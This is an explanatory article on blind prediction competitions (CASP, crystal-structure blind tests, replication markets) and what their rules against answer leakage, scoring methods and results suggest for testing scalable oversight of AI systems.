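# Blind prediction competitions and replication markets as models for testing AI oversight

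## What is a blind prediction test, and why does AI oversight need one?

A blind prediction test measures how well people or computer programs can predict something by having every participant commit to an answer before any of them could have learned the correct one. Such tests suit fields where results look obvious in hindsight but few people could have predicted them. Structural biologists, crystallographers and social scientists each run a version. Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems have a related problem. They want to know whether a supervision method leads people to correct answers on questions they could not settle alone, and a test of this means little if those people could have found the answers without the method.

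Suppose a chemist makes a new compound, measures its melting point and seals the figure in an envelope. A colleague who has seen only the compound's formula writes down his estimate and signs it. Then they open the envelope. The colleague has made a *blind prediction*, one that he submitted and fixed before he could have learned the answer. The chemist's figure is the *ground truth*, the answer against which they score the prediction, and the question resolves when they open the envelope. The exercise fails if the colleague had already seen the chemist's notebook, or if an old handbook turns out to list the compound's melting point. Both are cases of *answer leakage*, in which information about the answer reaches a predictor by any route before the deadline, whether or not anyone cheated.

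A *retrospective test* uses questions whose answers somebody already knew when the predictors made their predictions. In the simplest kind, the questions come from the handbook. If the colleague is asked for the melting point of aspirin, a correct answer may reflect skill at chemistry or just a good memory. The envelope test is also retrospective, because the chemist had already read her thermometer. Her knowledge can bias the test even with the card sealed, since she might choose a compound that suits her colleague or hint at the answer in how she asks the question. If he predicts before she takes the measurement, this problem goes away. The ground truth is then *unanticipatable*, meaning that no participant or organiser can know it or look it up when the predictions go in. The colleague can still reason towards it from the melting points of similar compounds.

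Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular three-dimensional shapes, and finding a shape by experiment is slow. Every two years since 1994, an organisation called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has asked research groups to predict shapes that experimenters are about to determine or have not yet made public. Each molecule or complex in a round is a *target*. The organisers release its sequence, groups submit models of its structure by a deadline, and independent scientists called *assessors* compare the models with the experimental result. Assessors may not compete in the category they score. According to CASP (2026), the 2026 round also included RNA, DNA and the binding of small molecules to proteins, and drew models from over 100 research centres.

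Chemists who predict crystal structures work on a related problem. A drawing of a small molecule does not show how copies of it will pack together in a solid, and the same molecule may pack in more than one way. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), which curates a database of crystal structures, has held blind tests of these predictions since 1999. According to CCDC's *CSP Blind Tests*, the organisers choose molecules whose crystal structures someone has solved but not published, so only a few people know the answers. They release only the two-dimensional molecular structure and the solvate conditions (whether solvent molecules sit inside the crystal), and participants then have a year to make their predictions.

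Replication markets date from the 2010s and deal with published research claims, at first mostly in psychology and economics. A *replication* tests a published claim again on new data, and by the usual convention it succeeds if the effect is statistically significant in the original direction. Before the result comes out, traders buy and sell shares that pay, say, one dollar if a named study replicates and nothing if it does not. A share trading at 60 cents implies about a 60% probability of replication. Often the replicating team has not finished collecting its data, so nobody can look at the result early.

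### Supervising a system that may know more than its supervisors

*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, says the need arises with systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the better case. In another, a model criticises a piece of work so that a person can see its flaws. In his 2023 slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described the aim as correct answers to factual questions "no human could otherwise answer".

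That aim makes the methods hard to test, because if no human could otherwise answer the question, it is unclear who could grade the result. *Sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed into an experimental design, avoids this problem. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts or access to anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when they judge how well the non-experts did.

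Cotra's example was to test whether people with no clinical training can get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or a medical text. These people are in the position everyone would be in with a system more capable than any human, except that in the experiment experts can still check the advice. Researchers then revise the method and repeat the test, hoping to find a technique that works on the first attempt without an expert check.

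In their trial, Bowman and colleagues gave participants a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, many in specialist subjects. The other came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little to read a whole story.

| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
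|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either alone and fell short of expert level, as they should in a successful sandwiching experiment. But no experts took part, and the researchers marked the work against answer keys that came with the datasets. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, a compromise they acknowledged has no counterpart in real oversight. They excluded two of the ten participants, who had scored 84% and 89% without the model, well above the model's best results. Including them would have broken the experiment's premise, since the model had little to offer them. The design is informative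 only if non-experts perform worse than the model and the model performs worse than experts.

Researchers still use this method. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert works with a strong model to produce a document, and an expert who took no part judges how well the final version matches what the non-expert wanted. There is little evidence from outside such experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

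### When the model outgrows the answer key

As models improve, the gap between the model and the experts in a sandwiching experiment shrinks. Bowman's slides cite a score of 39% for GPT-4 with web search on GPQA, a set of science questions that people with PhD-level training wrote to be hard for specialists in other sciences, even with Google. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, against paid online participants on the Diamond subset of GPQA. The model scored 68.2%, and the participants' majority vote scored 44.3%.

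Across all eight datasets in the main comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the humans 49.9%. The humans were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Letting the more confident party decide, by the best rule the researchers found, raised accuracy to 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the model alone. The participants were laypeople, so these results cover the non-expert side of a sandwiching experiment and don't directly measure how experts would do.

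The most advanced AI systems are hard to oversee partly because they work across many fields. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that even the best experts know only one narrow area, so they cannot judge an advanced system's answer to a problem that spans several. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a consequence for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They write that researchers can currently test their solutions reliably only on models weaker than humans.

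An answer key can stand in for the expert, as it did in the Anthropic trial. But a model may have memorised the answers, or may look them up if it has web access. For example, a question written in 2023 about who would win the 2024 US presidential election was a fair test of any model trained before the vote, but it only tests the memory of most models trained since. Developers report a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, but Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) argue in *ForecastBench-Sim* that a competitive benchmark cannot rely on those reports to rule out contamination.

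A subtler worry is that experimenters who hold the answer key can bias the test without meaning to. They can keep the questions on which a favoured method does well, or adjust the instructions until the score rises. Sandwiching is prone to this because researchers mark the answers in each cycle and so learn which version of the method to keep.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two stand-ins for tasks that people cannot supervise well. One is a task that is easy for a specialist to judge but not for a layperson, which is sandwiching again. The other is research completed after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't have memorised the result if the stated cutoff is accurate, but the researchers already know it, and anyone with a search engine may be able to find it.

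Asking a question that nobody can yet answer removes all these routes at once. It also removes the need for an expert who knows more than the AI system, because the answer can be checked against the result of an experiment or an event. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions a task of this kind in its alignment research agenda: advice on experimental design, where feedback comes only after someone has run the experiment. The drawback is delay, since live forecasting questions can take weeks or months to resolve, as Lee and colleagues point out.

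However strict its secrecy, a blind prediction test still relies on questions that eventually have a known answer, even if that takes six months. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) warns that oversight methods that do well in experiments may do so only in domains where ground truth is available. Many questions a supervisor might want to ask an AI system, such as whether a plan is wise, may never have such a clear answer.

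### Secrecy and predictability

It would be easy to conclude that the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to know. Tomorrow's coin toss is perfectly secret: nobody can leak it, memorise it or look it up. It is also useless as a test, because the best forecaster in the world and a child should both say 50%. Secrecy is a matter of who has access to the answer. Predictability is a matter of how far skill and the available evidence can take someone who has no access. The two vary independently, and a useful question is fully secret and partly predictable. (Whether the sun will rise tomorrow fails from the other side, since everyone gets it right.)

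Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built this distinction into a system in which some AI agents write forecasting questions and others vet them. The vetting instructions give a coin toss as their example of a bad question. A question about whether bitcoin will reach a certain price is acceptable, though more research adds little once a forecaster has worked out a probability from option prices. A question about a contested election is better, because careful interpretation of trends and polls can improve the forecast. The instructions also favour questions on which two good forecasters could differ by 20 percentage points without either being clearly wrong.

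The same requirement applies when the forecaster is a person working with an AI system. If insight would not change the forecast, good and bad methods of supervision will get the same score.

### Scoring a probability

Partly predictable questions call for answers in the form of probabilities, and these need a scoring rule. The usual one goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities *p* and the outcomes *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

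Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *x*)²

Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and the score is their average, (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09)/3 = 0.163. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so this forecaster did better than that, despite thinking the second event was more likely than not.

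The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Let *q* be the true probability of an event and *f* the forecast. The event happens with probability *q* and costs (1 − *f*)²; it fails to happen with probability 1 − *q* and costs *f*². The expected score is therefore

*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

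The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *f* = *q*. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 50% instead raises the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. Many reasonable-looking rules don't reward honesty this way. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same person would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so would have a reason to exaggerate.

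No skill can remove the second term, *q*(1 − *q*). For a coin toss it is 0.25, which is the whole score if the forecast is 50%. Nobody observes *q* in real life, but Lee and colleagues ask models about simulated worlds, such as a city-building game, and estimate *q* by replaying each world 1,000 times from the same starting point. This lets them score the first term alone, which they call the excess Brier score.

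The 1,499 questions used by Bosse and colleagues were partly predictable. About 29% resolved as yes, so a forecaster who knew that share in advance and answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.21, where lower is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.134. Stronger models could not have done better in this way if the questions had been about coin tosses.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. But if 29% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 29% every time is calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell events apart, and statisticians can split it into components that measure each separately. The AUC measures only ranking.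 It is the chance that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

All these measures need many questions. If the true probability is always 70%, a forecaster who says 60% loses to one who says 70% by an average of only 0.01 per question, and chance shifts the gap on any single question by far more than that. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions.

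## How does CASP collect predictions before anyone knows the answer?

CASP has no laboratory, so its organisers rely on structural biologists who agree to keep a new structure private while others try to predict it. For the 2026 round, CASP17, the organisers released the first targets on 27 April, and the closing conference began in Rome on 30 November.

### One target, from offer to score

CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* let experimenters offer a structure by web form, by email, or by marking it as a CASP target when they deposit it in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of molecular structures. The organisers reply within three days. They ask for at least a month between the offer and any public release, and they need the sequence straight away but the atomic coordinates only by September. People who only want a protein modelled cannot submit its sequence. CASP's *Questions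 and Answers* refer them to public databases and prediction programs, because CASP exists to test methods and without an experiment there would be no structure to check the predictions against.

One target from July 2026 was a piece of RNA (an intron, which cells normally cut out of a longer RNA) bound to a protein. CASP's *Target List* (2026) gives its dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Organisers release the sequences as target M1439, with the number of copies of each chain marked unknown |
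| 16 July | Deadline for automatic servers |
| 27 July | Deadline for human groups; organisers re-release the complex as M2439, now listed as one copy of each chain |
| 30 July | Second deadline for servers |
| 10 August | Second deadline for human groups |
| 13 August | Deadline for estimates of how accurate the submitted structures are |

A server is a program that receives the sequence over the internet and returns its answer without human intervention. According to CASP's *Registration Instructions*, servers have 72 hours, while other groups usually have two weeks and may combine human knowledge and machine methods in any way. Some targets go only to servers. Because the two kinds of entry are separate, assessors can see what a program does alone and what people add.

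The windows are short partly because experimenters keep working on the structures while CASP collects predictions. CASP planned even shorter windows for RNA and DNA targets in 2026, explaining that experimenters can now solve some of these structures quickly. In the first week, CASP gave servers two days for most RNA targets and four days for the larger ones it released on the Friday.

Each team may submit up to five models of a target. In CASP, a "model" is a predicted structure, and a "method" is the program that made it. Teams use nearly the whole allowance. Partway through the 2026 season, CASP had received 25,945 submissions, of which 5,668 were labelled "model 1", or about 4.6 submissions for every "model 1" (CASP, 2026). The numbering prevents a team from waiting for the answer and then pointing to whichever of its five guesses came closest.

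A laboratory could also get extra guesses by registering several times. CASP therefore limits people to one regular group and one server group unless they explain beforehand why they need more, for example to compare two kinds of method. The organisers may later disqualify extra groups if they find no valid difference between them. Even so, the three best groups on single proteins in CASP16, the 2024 round, all came from the same laboratory, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*.

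The experimenters had to deliver their coordinates by 1 September 2026. The assessors scored the models between August and October, and CASP planned to publish the results on its website one day before the conference.

### What each rule guards against

Until predictions close, CASP asks experimenters not to release papers, preprints, PDB entries or conference materials describing the structure. The submission instructions also rule out pictures on web pages and abstracts. Even without coordinates, a picture may show a skilled modeller which of several candidate folds is right.

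Many CASP targets are retrospective tests, because a structure marked as a CASP target on its way into the PDB has already been solved. The test is blind as long as the experimenters keep the structure secret from the predictors, but CASP has no technical means of enforcing this. An experimenter could describe a solved structure to a friend in a competing group, and the organisers might never find out.

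The rules for assessors address bias that could enter after the deadline. Three-dimensional shapes can reasonably be compared in many ways, and the choice of measure can change which group ranks first. So assessors can't compete in the part of the experiment they judge, and participants must send their questions to the organisers, not the assessors. Assessors may add new measures, but where possible they also apply those of the previous round, so that readers can tell how much of a change in the ranking comes from the scoring.

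Every group must also describe its method in an abstract. Under the timetable, a group that doesn't submit one gets "no recognition by the assessors and no talk at the conference." If a winning method were kept secret, the result would show only that someone could predict structures well. The abstracts let other groups learn from the winners and let assessors check whether two entries from one laboratory really differ.

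The two-stage release in the table is newer. Many proteins work in assemblies of several chains, and the *stoichiometry* of an assembly is the number of copies of each chain in it. Telling predictors that a protein forms a ring of six reveals a good part of the answer, and a biologist who starts from a sequence usually doesn't have that information. CASP16 introduced a phase in which the organisers withheld the stoichiometry, and in CASP17 they withheld it for the first release of every protein target.

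After the first stage closes, the organisers release the complexes again with the stoichiometry, sometimes very soon afterwards. Predictions for M1439 closed at 9:00 a.m. Pacific time, and M2439 was due out at 9:30. Releasing M2439 an hour earlier would have revealed part of the answer while predictions for M1439 were still open. Comparing the two stages shows whether a group failed because it guessed the wrong number of chains or because it put the right number together badly. Predicting stoichiometry is also a separate task. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) list it among the CASP17 tasks in which a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first.

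Three days into the second stage, a team called MassiveFold gives all groups a large set of models made with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's family of prediction programs. In CASP16 there were about 8,000 models per target. A group that uses them only has to recognise a good structure, so the organisers can test that skill separately from the ability to generate one.

### When the answer gets out early

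CASP7, the 2006 round, shows what happens when secrecy fails. Ethan's forum thread *Latest news from CASP7* (2006) preserves the organisers' emails from that summer. The thread is on the website of Rosetta@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to a protein-modelling laboratory.

Predictions for target T0295 were due by 15 June. On 14 June the organisers announced that the PDB had released the structure early, and they closed the target that day. They had a rule for such cases. Each target had a "soft" deadline three weeks after its release, and if the structure came out after that deadline, assessors would score the models that had arrived by the soft deadline. For T0295 that was 12 June, so the organisers cancelled every later model, including those they had already confirmed.

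Two days later, the organisers learned that a paper on the protein in target T0294 had appeared less than three weeks after they released the target, so they cancelled it and scored no models. The paper came from a different group, so the laboratory that had offered the structure was not at fault. David Baker, who led one of the competing teams, wrote in the thread that two members of his laboratory had already put a fair amount of work into the target. In July the organisers cancelled T0377 after another crystallography centre solved its structure and the PDB released it.

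No confidentiality agreement could have prevented the last two cases, because CASP can bind only the people who offer a structure, and not rivals who are working on the same molecule and may never have heard of the competition. The same thing happened in 2026, when the organisers released M1370, a complex of RNA and protein, on 4 June and cancelled it the next day because another group's structure had come out.

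CASP can also lose a target because its structure is accidentally released early. Between its main rounds, CASP once ran a continuous version called CASP ROLL, which gave servers three days and other groups at least three weeks to submit predictions, according to beta_helix, a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit. In another post, *Fourth CASP ROLL target R0004 has been cancelled*, beta_helix passed on an email in which the organisers withdrew the target because the PDB had released its structure a week early.

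The organisers now leave more time between the prediction deadline and the release of the structure. In 2006 the PDB held CASP structures back for at least four weeks, but some prediction windows were longer, such as the six weeks allowed for T0301. PDBj's *Call for Targets*, a notice from the archive's Japanese branch, gives the hold for 2026 as eight weeks, and predictors now have two to four. An early release is therefore less likely to fall inside the window, though a rival laboratory could still reveal the answer before it closes.

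CASP has lost few targets to known leaks. The organisers chose 104 for CASP7 and still had 100 they called "uncompromised" when they released the last one. But they can only count the leaks they notice, and they may miss a private conversation because it leaves no public trace, unlike a published paper or a PDB entry.

### When the answer never comes

When CASP asks about a structure that nobody has solved yet, not even the experimenter knows the answer, but the experiment may fail. *Target highlights in CASP14* (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021) reports that 39 research groups from 15 countries offered 65 proteins and complexes for the 2020 round. The organisers released all of them and later cancelled eight, about 12%, because the experimenters had not solved the structures in time. In the next round, they lost five of 98 targets because no structure was available. Missing structures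 removed a larger share of targets in these two rounds than all causes combined did in CASP7, and the predictions for those targets went unscored. The lost targets are also good evidence that nobody knows the answers to some of CASP's questions when they are asked.

Experimenters solved five of the CASP14 structures by using models that competitors had submitted. A laboratory may have good measurements that it can't interpret until an accurate prediction gives it a starting point. This is a slight problem for a blind test, because the ground truth for those targets wasn't entirely independent of the predictions. The finished structure still has to fit the measurements, which limits how far a wrong model could mislead the experimenters.

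The sequence given to predictors can also be wrong. On 30 August 2026, 15 days after the deadline, the organisers cancelled R2453, a short RNA of 22 units, because they had released the wrong sequence.

### Relatives in the database

A protein's structure may be easy to guess even if it has been kept perfectly secret. *Homologous* proteins, which descend from a common ancestor, tend to keep similar shapes even after their sequences have drifted apart. If the PDB already holds the structure of a close relative, a predictor can use it as a template and adjust the details.

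One CASP14 target was a protein from the surface of the virus that causes chickenpox, in complex with a human antibody that blocks infection. The PDB already held structures of the matching protein from other herpesviruses. The organisers gave servers the viral protein alone, and the five best scored between 86 and 90 out of 100. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to the known related structures. The best model was still quite inaccurate in the two regions where the antibody attaches. The experimenters most wanted to see the contact between antibody and virus, but when groups tried to predict the whole complex, none placed the antibody correctly. A high score on the viral protein was therefore little indication of whether a program could have helped the experimenters.

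Groups may use known structures of related molecules as templates. Every group can search the PDB for them, and working from them is part of the skill of prediction. But a target with close relatives mainly tests whether a program can find and copy them, and a round full of such targets would make prediction look closer to solved than it is. CASP reports that both deep learning and older methods "fail badly" on RNA and DNA when no homologous structure is available.

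In 2006 the organisers kept targets that closely resembled known structures and marked them more strictly. They told predictors in advance that T0326 was such a target and that the assessor would look at its side chains, the small groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone. For targets above some threshold of similarity, assessors looked for what a model added to its template. The organisers did not announce the threshold beforehand, so groups could not save their effort for those targets.

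For CASP17, the organizers relied more on choosing hard targets. They asked for antibodies and other immune molecules bound to their targets, with no close relatives in the set. They also asked for proteins that sit in cell membranes, assemblies of more than 1,000 amino acids, and proteins from viruses and parasites. Many of the viral and parasite proteins have few known relatives even by sequence, so current programs have less of the evidence they depend on. The call for targets also offered experimenters a quick test using AlphaFold3, which DeepMind released in 2024. If the program can produce a high-quality model, the structure is probably too easy, and the organizers wanted structures that it models poorly.

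Choosing targets that AlphaFold3 finds hard is practical, but it affects what the scores mean. The scores don't measure how well programs do on ordinary proteins, and a drop in the average from one round to the next may only mean that the organisers chose harder targets. This selection also puts methods that resemble AlphaFold3 at a disadvantage against methods that fail on different targets. An experimenter who has not yet solved the structure can judge whether AlphaFold3 has struggled only by the program's own confidence in its answer.

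### Who supplies the questions

Organisers can only turn away easy targets if they have more targets than they need. For CASP7 they received 154 offers and accepted 104. Four large centres that solved structures in bulk had each supplied more than 20. For CASP14 they released every target they received. The organisers acknowledge in their call for CASP17 that its narrower aims made targets even harder to find, and they planned for 50 to 100.

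CASP's targets all come from volunteers, who supplied 1,300 over its first sixteen rounds. The rewards are modest. Experimenters may co-author an article about their structures in a special journal issue, and a few get a prediction that helps them finish solving the structure. The organisers would like to show coordinates to the predictors by the end of November, but they let experimenters keep them confidential even after the assessment. If the coordinates stay confidential, outsiders can read the scores for that target but can't recompute them.

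### Who pays

CASP's public funding came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), through its institute for general medical sciences. *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, an entry in the grant database NIH RePORTER, lists an award of $638,990. By July 2025 this money had run out, and CASP relied on emergency support from the University of California, Davis, that was due to end on 8 August. The organisers had applied the year before to renew what news coverage described as an $800,000 grant, but had received no assurance from NIH. The university had told the two researchers who ran the programme that their jobs would end within weeks.

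At the end of that month John Moult, who co-founded CASP and chairs it, told the health news site STAT that a one-time gift from Google DeepMind would fund the competition for about twelve months. He did not disclose the amount. DeepMind had won CASP14 in 2020 with AlphaFold, which CASP's press release credited with accuracy comparable to that of laboratory experiments. John Jumper of DeepMind, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2, also sits on the scientific advisory board for CASP17.

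CASP's ordinary rules protect the scoring fairly well against a sponsor with an interest in the result. Outside laboratories produce the answers, independent assessors do the scoring, and the organisers don't need the coordinates until teams have submitted their predictions. CASP publishes all the predictions and numerical results, so a rival who suspects that a ranking is skewed can check it, at least for targets whose coordinates are public. The advisory board also includes David Baker and other scientists who develop competing methods, so DeepMind is not the only interested party with a say.

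The rules offer less protection against bias in what CASP chooses to test. The organisers decide which categories to run and which offers to accept, so a sponsor could in principle gain from a round that favours its strengths. In CASP17, however, the organisers asked for structures that DeepMind's own program could not handle. DeepMind also has less at stake now. Scientific American reported the break-up of its AlphaFold team in August 2026, which Moult called "not surprising".

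If the gift lasted the expected twelve months, it ran out at about the same time, while the assessors were still working. CASP's website lists the NIH institute as its sponsor, but that alone does not show that the institute has renewed the grant.

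## What did CASP reveal about the accuracy of experts and programs?

For about twenty years, CASP recorded slow progress in predicting the structures of single proteins. Accuracy then rose so much in 2018 and 2020 that little room for improvement remained. Programs have since become much better at predicting complexes of several proteins, but they still do badly on RNA and on antibodies bound to their targets. Most of these findings are based on a single score.

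### How the main score works

The amino acids in a protein chain are called residues. To compare a model with the experimental structure, a program lays one over the other and measures how far each residue lies from its true position, using one carbon atom per residue. GDT_TS (global distance test, total score) is the average of four percentages, the shares of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of where they should be:

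GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈)/4

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart. If a model places 40% of residues within 1 ångström, 62% within 2, 80% within 4 and 94% within 8, it scores (40 + 62 + 80 + 94)/4 = 69.

Root mean square error is a simpler measure, but a few badly placed residues can make a mostly correct model score poorly. Suppose a model of a 100-residue protein gets 90 residues exactly right and puts a tail of ten residues 30 ångströms away from its true position. The model's GDT_TS is 90, but with the correct residues aligned, its root mean square error is √(0.1 × 30²), or about 9.5 ångströms, which looks like a complete failure.

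A model that scores about 50 usually has the right overall fold but many wrong details. It might place 15%, 35%, 62% and 88% of residues within the four distances. A biologist could probably recognise what kind of protein it is, but about two thirds of the residues are more than 2 ångströms out, which is too inaccurate for designing a drug to fit a pocket. A model that scores 90 might place 72%, 92%, 97% and 99% of residues within those distances. CASP's organisers informally treat 90 as competitive with experiment, since two laboratories that solve the same protein can get slightly different structures. A model with that score may still have the side chains wrong, because GDT_TS only measures the backbone.

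Before scoring, CASP divides large proteins into *domains*, compact parts that fold more or less independently. It also removes stretches that differ between copies of the protein in the experimental structure, so that predictors don't lose points where the correct position is unclear.

### From small steps to AlphaFold2

Before 2016, predictors who could use the known structure of a closely related protein as a template mostly copied it and had trouble improving on the copy. Progress was so slow that CASP appointed no assessor for proteins with such templates in the 2016 round, CASP12. Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, evaluated the models himself and found some improvement. Successes without a template were rare enough for assessors to discuss individually. In the 2014 round, Kinch, Li and colleagues singled out a protein of 256 residues that David Baker's group had predicted correctly.

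Much of the later progress came from evolutionary evidence. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other more likely to survive. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of related sequences, and a program can use such pairs to infer which parts of the chain are close to each other. In CASP13, the 2018 round, leading groups used deep neural networks to predict distances from these patterns. By the organisers' figures, the best models of proteins without a template averaged a GDT_TS of 65.7, up from 52.9 in 2016. According to CASP, the 2018 round was the first in which predictors got the folds of most proteins right.

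AlphaFold2 made a larger jump at CASP14 in 2020. DeepMind reported a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 for the hardest class. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the program matched experimental accuracy on 70 of nearly 100 targets. The two reports are consistent, because if 90 is the mark for experimental accuracy and well over half the targets reached it, the median must be above 90. CASP ranks groups by adding up how far each scored above the average on every target. AlphaFold2 scored 244 on that measure, and the runner-up, Baker's group, scored 91.

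DeepMind did not enter the 2022 round, CASP15. Most of the best groups used AlphaFold2 in some way, and none stood far above the rest. The big gain was in predicting protein complexes. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* covers 37 complexes and 21,941 submitted models. Predictors produced high-quality models for about 40% of the complexes, up from 8% two years earlier.

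In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych (2025) counts 110 research groups and 101 targets in CASP16, the 2024 round. The field as a whole missed no single-domain fold, but individual entries varied. In CASP's results table, the top-ranked entry, a server called Yang-Server, averaged 87.6 over 84 domains and scored above 80 on 69 of them, but it scored below 40 on one. KiharaLab, which ranked seventh, scored above 50 on all 84.

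The entry that ran DeepMind's AlphaFold3 server ranked 26th, with an average of 86.3 over 83 domains, only 1.3 points below the best entry.

The organisers called the CASP16 results a plateau. For single proteins, this may be mostly because accuracy is already close to its maximum. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see barely any room for improvement in the backbone. Once scores pass 90, errors in the predicted structure are also hard to distinguish from uncertainty in the experiment.

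Predictions of protein complexes still have much room for improvement. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, particularly antibodies bound to their targets, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. One likely reason is a lack of evolutionary evidence. An antibody develops within weeks in one person or animal, so its residues and those of its target have not had a long shared history in which to change together. Programs also often fell short of experimental accuracy when they predicted how small molecules bind to proteins, which matters for drug design.

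### First results from CASP17

CASP17's organisers designed the 2026 round around these weaknesses. The first news coverage of the results is about a joint team from Nankai University and the Tianjin supercomputer centre. Mao and Yang report that the team ranked first on single proteins, both on overall score and on the accuracy of the whole structure. It also ranked first on immune complexes and on protein complexes overall, both in the first stage, when groups did not know how many copies of each chain to use, and in the two stages combined. For complexes of protein with RNA or DNA, it ranked first only among servers.

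Mao and Yang give ranks but no scores, and their information came from the supercomputer centre, which was part of the winning team. Ranks alone can't show whether predictions in a category improved, because the best group on immune complexes would have come first whether it solved most of them or only a few more than its rivals. Measuring progress would require the share of immune complexes that groups predicted correctly, to compare with the quarter or so that each group managed on the hardest CASP16 complexes.

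The team's method, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among the structures they produce. Leading groups in CASP16 also improved their results by preparing better inputs for AlphaFold programs. The first-place finishes are therefore weak evidence that anyone has found a new way to predict structures that AlphaFold gets wrong.

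### What blindness added

Scientists accepted AlphaFold2's result within days, although nobody outside DeepMind could run the program. The company published the full method and the code in July 2021, more than seven months after the conference. DeepMind could not choose the proteins or the measure used in CASP. If it had announced a median score of 92 on proteins it had chosen itself, other scientists would have asked whether the program had trained on those proteins or on close relatives.

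People believed the result partly because AlphaFold2's lead was large enough to hold under any reasonable scoring method, and because some experimenters used its models to finish structures they had been unable to solve. The blind test also mattered, because even a large lead would have been much easier to doubt if DeepMind had set the test itself.

For RNA, blind testing had the opposite effect. It began with RNA-Puzzles, whose organisers set each puzzle as its structure was solved, because there were too few new structures for a whole season. According to Das (2023), it became clear in 2021 that experimenters were solving structures fast enough to supply a CASP season. CASP15 then included 12 RNA targets. The organisers hoped that AI's success on proteins would draw protein modellers to RNA structure prediction.

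Das and fellow assessors found that the top-ranked groups for RNA structure prediction in CASP15 did not use deep learning, and that the groups that did use it scored significantly worse. Some developers had been claiming that deep learning had already solved the problem.

CASP16 was a larger test, in which 65 groups submitted predictions for 42 RNA and DNA targets. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues report in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* that no prediction of a natural RNA with a previously unseen structure scored above 0.8 on the TM-score, a measure of similarity that reaches 1 for a perfect match. CASP concludes that deep learning methods for RNA and DNA are usually no better than classical ones, based on this round and a later contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.

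| | AlphaFold2 on proteins | Deep learning on RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Accuracy close to experiment | Problem solved |
| Blind test | CASP14, nearly 100 targets | CASP15, 12 targets; CASP16, 42 RNA and DNA targets |
| Result | Median GDT_TS of about 92 | Behind the best classical groups in CASP15; no TM-score above 0.8 on new natural RNA structures in CASP16 |

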